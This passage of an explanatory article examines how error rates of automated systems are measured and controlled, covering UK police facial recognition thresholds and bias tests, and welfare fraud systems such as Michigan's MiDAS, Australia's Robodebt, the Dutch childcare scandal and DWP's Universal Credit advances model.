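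The police search a national database about 100 times larger than the test database. It contains many more people who might resemble a suspect, which raises the false positive rate. Crime scene pictures are also often worse than the test photographs, which tends to lower the scores of correct matches. A threshold of 0.85 might therefore work much better or worse for the police than it did in the laboratory.

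The effect on each group also depends on whom the police are looking for. A false match usually resembles the suspect in sex and ethnicity, and police search for far more men than women. The laboratory estimated who would be wrongly returned as the best match if suspects had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people arrested in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, 9% would be Black women, who make up 1% of arrests, and 29% would be White men, who make up 69%.

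### Were the lost leads any good?

At 25,000 searches a month, a fall from 56% to 14% cuts the number that return a possible match from 14,000 to 3,500. If each of these searches counts as one lead, the forces lost 10,500 leads a month. How serious that loss was depends on how many of those leads pointed to the right person, which the two percentages don't measure.

Here are two possibilities. The first uses the laboratory's figures for raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90. The second uses invented figures for blurred pictures, where a higher threshold rejects many correct matches. Both assume that the higher threshold eliminates false matches.

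| | Clear pictures | Blurred pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding someone in the database, before and after | 99.0%, then 91.9% | 90%, then 30% |
| Searches that found the right person before | 3,770 | 10,500 |
| Searches that found the right person after | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| Correct leads lost | 270 | 7,000 |
| False leads avoided | 10,230 | 3,500 |

With clear pictures, the higher threshold avoids about 38 false leads for every correct one it loses, so returning to the lower threshold makes sense only if losing a correct lead is more than about 38 times as bad as following a false one. With blurred pictures, returning to it makes sense if losing a correct lead is more than half as bad as following a false one.

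Police could have checked which possibility was closer to the truth by following up a random sample of 100 lost leads. About 3 would be correct in the first case and 67 in the second, a difference too large to be explained by sampling error. Wilding and Boffey describe forces complaining about the number of leads, but don't mention such a check.

### The case for the lower threshold

The police and the Home Office argue that a false match does little harm because people check it. According to the Home Office, a trained operator compares the pictures first, then an investigating officer reviews the match and looks for other evidence. Officers must treat the result as intelligence, and the software makes no decisions. If this works, most false matches take up a few minutes of an operator's time, while a missed match could leave a rapist unidentified. Even a ratio of 38 to 1 might then be worth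 accepting.

Some evidence supports this view. According to the police chiefs' documents, by November 2025 no force had reported a wrongful arrest resulting from a search of the national database. But nobody knows how many people officers had questioned after a false match, and the laboratory's test did not cover human review.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, objected that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. That is a good reply to a force that merely wants more leads, but it is less convincing if the lost leads would have identified violent offenders, because their victims have rights too. The police needed to show that they were losing leads of that kind.

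The Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use the searches, and the inspectorate published its report in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of The Guardian's coverage, quotes the inspectors as finding that some investigators did not know the results were "intelligence rather than evidence". Some did not make enough further enquiries before acting on a match. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they took inappropriate action. Some users also searched with blurred pictures or pictures of several people.

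*Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, attributes further figures to the inspectorate. Forces ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. If officers acted on one in 1,000 of those matches without a proper check, there would be about 216 such cases a year. The inspectors also found that police did not always record their searches, and an innocent person might never learn that a face search had made them a suspect, so the absence of reported wrongful arrests is less reassuring.

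The argument for the lower threshold depends on human review catching nearly every false match. These findings show that the police could not assume it would, although they do not show that human review usually fails.

### Which threshold do the police use now?

Wilding and Boffey report that the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to disclose the current threshold. But the Home Office says that at the police's operational setting, the software finds the right person in "over 99%" of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the figure was 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80, so the police probably use a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

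The inspectorate's 74% supports the same conclusion, because it is even higher than the 56% from before the threshold was raised in 2024. Changes in picture quality or in the database could also explain part of that rise. How far the setting falls below 0.80 matters, because the laboratory's false positive rate for Black women was almost four times as high at 0.75 as at 0.80.

### The replacement algorithm and the new law

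The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from another company, IDEMIA, after a competition that took accuracy into account. The National Physical Laboratory tested it by a similar method. In December 2025 the Home Office said that police could use the new algorithm "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". By November 2026 the Home Office was describing the algorithm more simply. *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) calls it "highly accurate and without bias" and says forces can start to adopt it in 2027.

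The earlier description is more useful because it mentions settings. Cognitec's software also had no statistically significant difference in false positive rates between groups at a threshold of 0.85, but the police apparently use a lower one. If forces find that the new algorithm produces too few leads at the threshold where it treats groups equally, they will have the same reason to lower that threshold. They cannot copy the old threshold, since scores from different algorithms are not comparable.

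The government announced new legislation in the same statement. It plans to require independent tests for bias, write a legal code of practice, and create a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a police force that breaks the rules. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) explains that the watchdog will take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies.

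A watchdog with the power to stop a force would be an improvement, but a requirement to test the algorithm would not have prevented the reversal in 2024, because the laboratory had already tested it and the police chiefs knew the results. The law would also have to require forces to use the algorithm at a setting that passed the test, and to test it again before lowering the threshold. The announcement does not mention thresholds, so this may depend on the code of practice.

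### Controlling a change

The first safeguard is a named person responsible for the threshold. In 2024 the police chiefs' council already had the authority to change the national threshold, but it represents the forces that wanted more leads. A better rule would let the responsible person raise the threshold alone but lower it only with the agreement of someone independent, such as the new watchdog. Lowering it needs this extra check because staff will complain about missing leads, while people whom the software wrongly matches may not know that it happened.

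The owner should also record the reason for a change, including how it is likely to change the number of true and false matches in each group. "Fewer investigative leads" is not an adequate reason, because it counts true and false matches together. The council's documents recorded the effect on bias and on the number of leads, which is better than many institutions manage, but the number of correct leads mattered most.

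Before the change takes effect, the institution needs to test the system again at the new setting. Police could take old pictures of suspects whom they later identified by DNA or fingerprints, and search for them at both thresholds. This would show how many more suspects the lower threshold finds, without police acting on any of the matches. Using cases that police solved with face searches would make the software look better than it is, because it worked in those cases. To count false matches, police could search the full national database for volunteers who have never been in custody. The volunteers should include enough people from each group to detect a difference that would matter.

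Sometimes an institution cannot wait for a test before lowering the threshold. If a child is missing, police may reasonably want to see weaker matches at once. The owner could allow a lower threshold for that search only, with a recorded reason and a second operator to check the results. Permanently lowering the threshold for every search would be a crude way to deal with a few urgent cases. Police could also use a lower threshold for identifying a dead body, where a false match is unlikely to lead to an arrest, than for finding a suspect.

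Finally, the institution should publish the threshold, the test results and any change. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs did. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), because the ICO had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Publication would have forced the police to defend their decision while it was still in force, though it might not have changed it.

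Publishing a threshold probably wouldn't help criminals avoid detection, since a suspect cannot tell what score a CCTV picture will get. The Metropolitan Police already publishes the threshold for each deployment of its live cameras.

### Live cameras in London

A false alert from live facial recognition can lead officers to stop an innocent person within minutes. POST, the UK Parliament's science research office, reports that 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using the technology by March 2026.

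POST reports that the Metropolitan Police uses a threshold of 0.6, slightly lower than the 0.64 the force used in Ilford. Neither can be compared with the 0.80 in the custody photograph test, which used different software. If the live software and cameras stay the same, the force can use results from days at 0.6 as a cautious estimate of false alerts at 0.64, but it cannot rely on results from days at 0.64 to show that returning to 0.6 is safe.

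In the year to September 2025, the force's system scanned 3,147,436 faces and produced 2,077 alerts, ten of which were false. The false alerts were therefore 0.0003% of faces or 0.48% of alerts. Someone deciding whether to walk down the street can use the first rate, which equals about a 1 in 315,000 chance of a false alert. The force can also use it to predict how many false alerts a deployment will produce. An officer who has just received an alert needs the second rate to judge how likely the alert is to be wrong. With only ten errors, the 95% confidence interval for the second rate runs from about 0.26% to 0.88%.

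The choice between these figures also matters when a force sets a limit on false alerts. If its policy had allowed one false alert per 1,000 faces, the force could have had 3,147 false alerts that year, more than 300 times the actual number. With the same 2,067 correct alerts, 60% of all alerts would have been wrong. A limit per face would therefore let managers lower the threshold a long way without breaching it. A limit on the share of alerts that are wrong would stop them much sooner, although a single false alert on a quiet day should not count as a breach.

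Eight of those ten false alerts involved Black people, an imbalance that the force called not statistically significant. Ten cases can be enough to show a significant difference, however, if the imbalance is large. Whether this one is significant depends on how many of the people who walked past the cameras were Black, as this table shows:

| Share of people scanned who were Black | Chance of eight or more in ten, if everyone had the same risk | How many times higher the false alert rate was for Black people |
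|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5% | 4 |
| 40% | 1.2% | 6 |
| 30% | 0.16% | 9 |
| 20% | 0.008% | 16 |

At the usual 5% significance level, the police are right only if about half or more of the people scanned were Black. If a fifth were Black, the chance of such an imbalance would be less than 1 in 10,000. The force could estimate the true share by having observers count a sample of passers-by where it uses the cameras. London's overall population would be a poor substitute because the force chooses where to put the cameras.

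Even a significant result would not prove that the software is biased. If the watchlist contains a large share of Black people, a Black passer-by has more chances to resemble someone on it, so the false alert rate for Black people can be higher even if the software compares all faces equally well. Better software will not fix an imbalance that comes from the watchlist, but a higher threshold would reduce false alerts from either cause.

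### The pause in Essex

Essex Police took a more cautious approach than the national police chiefs had in 2024. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that the force paused its live deployments after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, before the regulator audited it. The police chiefs could have kept the higher threshold while they checked the lost leads. This would not have required them to suspend the national search tool, which forces use 25,000 times a month and which is harder to suspend than live cameras.

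Before a force in this position restarts its cameras, it needs to know which error differs between groups. If the software wrongly flags one group more often, a higher threshold may help. If it recognises wanted people from one group less often, a higher threshold could widen the difference, as it did for Black subjects in the custody photograph test. The force cannot detect this second problem from its alert records, so it has to put volunteers on a test watchlist, have them walk past the cameras, and count how many the software misses at each threshold it might use.

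## Finding out the error rate after launch and deciding to stop

A police force can send volunteers past its cameras and count how many the cameras miss. A welfare office has to estimate its errors from real cases, because it can't recruit volunteers to commit typical frauds. The records it routinely keeps are a poor guide to those errors.

### Why ordinary records mislead

Suppose a system makes 1,000 fraud findings a year and 300 are wrong. Thirty of the people wrongly accused appeal, and 24 win. The office records 24 mistakes in 1,000 findings, or 2.4%, when the true figure is 30%. The 270 who didn't appeal may have missed the deadline, misunderstood the letter or given up. If nobody else appealed, 80% of appeals succeeded, which is a useful warning but doesn't measure the error rate either, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

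The system can also shape the records. Imagine two districts with 10,000 claims each, 5% of them fraudulent. The system flags 400 claims in the first district and 200 in the second, and does no better than chance. Investigators find 20 frauds in the first and 10 in the second. If the developers retrain the system on these records and treat every uninvestigated claim as honest, the first district will appear to have twice as much fraud, and the new version will probably flag even more people there.

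In a hospital, the measured error rate can instead be too high. If a doctor responds to a correct alert early enough to prevent an illness, the alert will count as false because the records show no illness.

### Auditing flagged and unflagged cases

To find the error rate after launch, auditors should check random samples of flagged and unflagged cases every month against evidence the system did not have. The flagged sample has to include people who never replied or who paid without complaint, because ordinary records don't show the mistakes in these cases. If staff review flags before acting on them, auditors can use the same sample to count wrong flags before and after the review.

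Estimating the fraud rate among unflagged cases takes longer. If 1% of them are fraudulent, 200 checks would find about two frauds, too few to show a trend. Over a year, 2,400 checks would find about 24, giving a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 1.5%. To avoid bothering honest claimants, the office should first check the records it already holds and contact people only if those records don't settle the case. The random checks also give developers better data for retraining, if they weight the cases properly.

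### A monitoring rule

Factories have long used control charts to tell a real change from ordinary variation, and the same method works for error rates. Suppose an office expects 10% of flags to be wrong and audits 200 a month. The standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points. Three standard errors above 10% is 16.4%, so with that limit the office raises an alarm if it finds 33 or more errors instead of the expected 20.

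The wide margin keeps false alarms rare but makes the rule slow to detect a small rise. The last column assumes 1,000 flags a month.

| True share of flags that are wrong | Chance of an alarm each month | Average wait for an alarm | Extra wrong flags by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 0.3% | 28 years | 0 |
| 12% | 4% | 27 months | 540 |
| 15% | 30% | 3 months | 160 |
| 20% | 91% | 1 month | 110 |

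The smallest rise does the most damage because it lasts so long. Auditing 800 flags a month would cut the average wait at 12% to under seven months but quadruple the cost.

A cheaper improvement is to keep a running total, which statisticians call a cumulative sum chart. Each month the office adds the number of errors found and subtracts 22, midway between the 20 errors expected at 10% and the 24 at 12%. If the total falls below zero, the office resets it to zero. If it reaches 20, the office raises an alarm. With 25, 27, 21, 30 and 27 errors in successive months, the total goes 3, 8, 7, 15, 20. The alarm comes in the fifth month, although no single month reached 33. At a true rate of 12%, this rule raises an alarm after about ten months on average instead of 27, and false alarms are about as rare.

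The 16.4% limit differs from the error rate the office has agreed to accept. If the office promised to keep wrong flags below 12%, a system running at 14% would break that promise but could still pass the monthly check for some time. The office can test the promise separately once a year. If 10% of 2,400 audited flags are wrong, the interval runs from about 8.9% to 11.3%, entirely below 12%.

### What should happen after an alarm

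If an office agrees on an error limit but not on what to do when the system exceeds it, it will probably end up arguing about the limit. The managers who learn of the breach may have championed the system, and the government may already have counted its savings. The UK government gave the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) £6.7 billion for work on fraud and error on the understanding that the work would save money, and official forecasts included the savings, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). An official who stops a system under such an arrangement has to explain a gap in the budget.

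Before launch, the office should therefore give someone not responsible for the system's savings the power to stop it. It should also decide which actions stop at once, what happens to people flagged since the last satisfactory audit, and what evidence would justify restarting. Amsterdam had not said how large a difference between groups it would tolerate, so its decision to end Smart Check was open to dispute.

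Switching everything off automatically would sometimes be a mistake, because the alarm may come from a change in how auditors judge cases, and a hospital that turns off its sepsis alerts may miss patients with sepsis. Under a good rule, the institution stops the most harmful action first. A welfare office, for example, can stop issuing penalties the same day, let staff keep reviewing flagged cases, and take up to two weeks to find the cause.

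Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* reports that the National Audit Office, which examines UK public spending, recommended that the tax authority, HMRC, state how much risk it will accept in its checks, so that staff can apply the same standard. The auditors also said that if HMRC lacks the staff to carry out a check as planned, it should reconsider the check's risks, costs and benefits.

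### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud from October 2013 to August 2015, often without any human decision. The best-known figure about MiDAS is that 93% of its findings were wrong. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts behind that figure. The state had reviewed 22,427 of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged and found that 20,965 of those reviewed were not fraud.

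That was only the first batch. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for people who had received a fraud penalty and not appealed:

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
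| Both | 62,784 | about 70% |

The 93% error rate is therefore correct for the first batch but too high for the automatic findings as a whole, because that batch, though large, was not representative. If the first batch is part of the 40,195, about 74% of the remaining automatic findings were wrong.

The 44% for cases with an investigator matches an interim figure from May 2017, when the Associated Press (2017) reported that the state had reversed about that share of the cases reviewed by then in which staff had played some part. The same day, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) put the share at 47.5%. The lower error rate suggests that investigators helped, but it doesn't show how much, because the cases referred to them may have differed from the start.

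The error rate also depends on what the state counted as an error. Most of the people whose fraud findings the state reversed had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. If the system's task had been to find overpayments, fewer than 35% of its findings would have been wrong. But it accused people of fraud and triggered penalties, so the higher figure is the right one to judge it by.

The state resolved 4,955 cases on appeal, about 7% of the total, so counting only successful appeals would have given an error rate of about 7% at most. But Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that a state audit in February 2016 found that only 8% of appeals confirmed the fraud. A second audit found that the agency had not properly notified people in 2014, so they could not appeal in time.

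Rising revenue may have made MiDAS look successful. According to MIRS News Service, a fund for penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, and people linked the growth to MiDAS. The agency later had to refund $20.8 million.

A small audit in the first month would have revealed the problem. If the agency had checked 200 automatic findings, expecting 10% to be wrong, it would have seen about 170 errors instead of 20, based on the error rate the state eventually found. The system made about 2,900 findings a month, so stopping it after three months would have spared most of the people it later accused.

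But the auditors would have needed better evidence than the system had. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records that point to a data import fault that often led MiDAS to accuse people on incomplete information. In other cases, an employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later discovered that the person had not earned them in the weeks they claimed benefits, so an auditor who looked only at the quarterly total would have made the same mistake.

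### Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake with income on a much larger scale. From 2015 to 2019 its welfare agency, Centrelink, ran a scheme that became known as Robodebt to find people who had earned more than they reported while claiming benefits. The scheme used a fixed rule rather than learning from data, but it sorted people into those who owed money and those who did not, so officials could have measured its error rate as they would for any classifier.

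The scheme worked roughly like this:

1. The tax office gave Centrelink the income that employers had reported for each person, usually as an annual total.
2. Software compared that total with the earnings the person had reported to Centrelink.
3. If the two differed, Centrelink asked the person to explain, which could mean finding payslips from years earlier.
4. If the person did not reply or could not supply the details, the software divided the income evenly across the fortnights of the employment period.
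5. It recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and demanded the difference.

Benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight, so the fourth step gave a reliable answer only if their income was steady. Take someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed a benefit for the other half. The employer reported the A$26,000 to the tax office but gave the whole year as the period of employment, so the software spread the money over all 26 fortnights. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above A$100. (The real rules were more complicated.)

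| Each fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | none claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | none claimed | A$50 |

The software would calculate that Centrelink had overpaid this person by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, and would issue a demand for A$5,850 to someone who owed nothing. Averaging over a full year could also hide a real overpayment. Someone who earned A$1,300 in one fortnight and did not report it would have average earnings of A$50 a fortnight, too low to affect the benefit.

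Early in 2017 officials acknowledged that about 20% of the people who received a first letter owed nothing once they had explained their income. They denied that this was an error rate, because the letter was only a question. That was a fair objection, but the figure also missed the worst cases, because people who could not explain their income received a debt based on averages and were counted as owing it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, asked the department that year whether it had modelled how many debts would be too high, and the department said it had not.

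Officials also had reason to doubt that the method was lawful. A royal commission found in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. The proposal to cabinet nevertheless said that no change in the law was needed. In 2017 a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals ruled several times that averages alone could not prove a debt. The department did not challenge these rulings, so no higher decision settled the question for everyone else. In 2018 an outside law firm reached the same conclusion in a draft opinion, but officials never had it finalised.

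The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, after its solicitor-general also advised against the method. A federal judge later put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against about 433,000 people. Some of these people had probably been overpaid and did owe something. The government repaid the money without working out each person's true debt, so the scheme's error rate is still unknown.

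Checking debts against payslips and bank records could have revealed the false debts within weeks. But officials who carried on despite legal warnings might also have ignored evidence of a high error rate. A stopping rule that someone outside the department could enforce would have been more likely to stop the scheme.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the way officials measured success encouraged false accusations. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the Dutch tax authorities adopted a model in 2013 to score childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. The model learned from experience, and one of its risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. When it selected parents, the authorities suspended their benefits and investigated them.

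They also had to show that their fraud detection recovered enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover its costs. A wrongful demand counted towards this target as much as a justified one. Parents' small mistakes were especially lucrative, because a missing signature or an incomplete payment of their own contribution could lead to a demand for a large sum.

Suppose a unit costs €1 million a year, and a parent who received €10,000 in benefits has underpaid €200 of their own contribution. If the unit demands the whole €10,000, it can cover its costs with 100 such parents. If it recovers only the missing €200, it needs 5,000. A manager who has to cover the unit's costs has a strong reason to treat mistakes as fraud, and an accurate count of wrongful demands would only make those costs harder to cover.

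Parents could do little to correct the records. When they asked which information was wrong or which documents were missing, the authorities often did not answer. If a self-learning model treats such cases as confirmed, it can learn to select similar parents. Amnesty International does not show how much this happened, and it describes the model as only one part of a scandal that also involved harsh rules and officials who ignored warnings. The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

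A recovery target is safer if the unit has to subtract money it took wrongly. If the unit recovers €3 million and a random audit suggests that 40% of this was not owed, it should report €1.8 million and repay the rest.

### The UK's model for benefit advances

DWP publishes more about its main fraud model than Michigan, Australia or the Netherlands did about theirs at the time. People who apply for Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for those on low incomes, can ask for an advance before their first payment. Since May 2022 the model has scored these requests for fraud risk and sent the riskiest to staff, who decide whether to pay.

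DWP's process has several good features. It mixes flagged requests with a control group, and staff do not see the score or know that the model sent the case. According to the fairness assessment in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the control group includes a random sample of requests the model rated low risk, which lets the department look for cases the model missed.

The main published result is that flagged requests were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as those in the control group. DWP says the control group combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the control group were flagged requests, its fraud rate would be at least half that of flagged requests, so the ratio could not exceed 2. DWP presumably weighted the results, or sampled the same fraction of high-risk and low-risk requests, so that the control group resembles all requests.

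Even then, the ratio alone does not give the error rate, because the share of flags that are wrong also depends on how common fraud is. That share would be 97% if 1% of all requests were fraudulent, and 71% if 10% were.

Another published figure comes close to settling the question. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025), a letter to Parliament, the department's most senior official, Peter Schofield, wrote that staff had rejected about 7,000 requests flagged by the model over three years. Dividing 7,000 by the number of flags would give the share that staff judged correct. But DWP's transparency record for the model, also called *Universal Credit Advances Model*, withholds the scale of its use. Here are three possibilities:

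| Requests flagged over three years | Rejected by staff | Approved by staff |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 70% | 30% |
| 30,000 | 23% | 77% |
| 100,000 | 7% | 93% |

The first row is unlikely given DWP's estimate that fraud and error made up no more than £60 million of the £0.8 billion paid in advances in 2024–25, or 7.5%. If no more than 7.5% of requests were fraudulent, at most about 22% of flags were right. This is only a rough guide, because the estimate is a share of the money paid out after fraud checks, not a share of requests.

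Such a high false discovery rate could still be acceptable. When the model flagged a request that was later approved, payment typically took one day longer, and DWP used to require every claimant to attend an appointment before being paid. A day matters to someone with no money for food, and flagged claimants may also have to find extra evidence, but a false fraud penalty in Michigan did far more harm. The savings are also small, at under £5 million in three years.

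DWP also counts every rejected request as a correct flag, so an honest person who could not produce the right document may be counted as a fraudster. A second member of staff could recheck a random sample of rejections to find out how often this happens.

Schofield also writes in the letter that DWP has no formal random enquiry programme to measure the share of advance requests that are fraudulent. The department has the expertise to run one, since its random checks of claims covered benefits that made up 91% of its spending in 2025–26, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts* (2026). The control group could provide a first estimate for advances if it is large enough and staff check it thoroughly.

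### Fairness tests and missing figures

DWP's fairness assessment compares how often the model flagged each group in 2024–25 with how often staff then rejected the request. A figure of 2 means twice the rate of the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Chance of a flag | Chance that a flag was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
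| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The department calls an outcome "good" if the two figures point in the same direction. By this test, the results for older claimants and non-UK nationals were a problem, and DWP decided to retrain the model while continuing to use it. (People over 65 were 49 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.)

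The test is a poor one. DWP rated the result for couples as good because both figures are below 1, but if 20% of flags on single claimants were right, only about 5% of those on couples were. Couples would then face about as many needless checks per request as single people, while the model found only a fifth as much fraud among them. Flags on non-UK nationals were about as accurate as those on UK nationals, but non-UK nationals received more than twice as many flags per person, so they were also more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged.

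DWP could not test for race, sex or disability, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its equality questions. Nationality is apparently not an input to the model. The IMA (2026), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, said data it saw on a visit to DWP had reassured it on this point, but it could not publish the details. A model can still treat nationalities differently through other features, as in Amsterdam.

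This openness is recent and came after outside pressure. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an earlier internal analysis that found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP released that analysis only after a freedom of information request. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* adds that the department went to court to keep some details of the model secret.

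Parliament has also struggled to get a clear answer. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, what share were upheld and how the results differed between groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), contains none of these figures. It says DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", which may be literally true, since the advances model sends requests to staff for review. In July, DWP had written to Parliament about the model's effectiveness in its *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

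DWP has a reason to keep some details of how the model works secret, because fraudsters could exploit them. But it is hard to see how they could exploit the share of flags that were wrong. In the transparency record, DWP says that it retrains the model after a "significant reduction in performance", but it does not say how large a reduction that is or what error rate would lead it to switch the model off.

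### Is targeting better than chance?

DWP runs a much larger programme, Targeted Case Review, to find mistakes in existing Universal Credit claims. It uses fixed rules to choose most of the claims to review, and staff or contractors then ask for evidence and interview the claimant. DWP can suspend payments to people who do not send the evidence within two weeks.

The National Audit Office found that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, while DWP had expected 24%. Staff found nothing wrong in roughly 740,000 of the 924,000 reviews. A random sample of claims for the department's annual statistics had an error rate of 24%, so the targeted reviews appeared to find errors less often than picking claims at random would.

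DWP says the two figures differ because the random sample counts any error of 10p or more, while reviewers look for larger ones. This is plausible, and a programme that finds fewer but larger errors could be worth more. In another document, the department says targeting finds errors in about 12 percentage points more claims. Both statements can be true only if they use different comparisons.

DWP could settle the matter by comparing the claims it already selects for review at random with the ones it targets, using the same staff and the same definition of an error. It mainly judges the programme by money saved, which reached £581 million by March 2025, against an expected £525 million. That figure doesn't show how many people went through a review that found no error.

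The comparison has become more urgent because DWP is now testing an AI model to choose claims for these reviews (IBTimes UK, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, 2026). Staff will still make the decisions. During the test, the department could split its reviews at random between claims chosen by the model, by the existing rules and by chance, without telling reviewers how each claim was chosen. If it also set in advance how much better the model must do than the other two methods, it could use the results to decide whether to continue.
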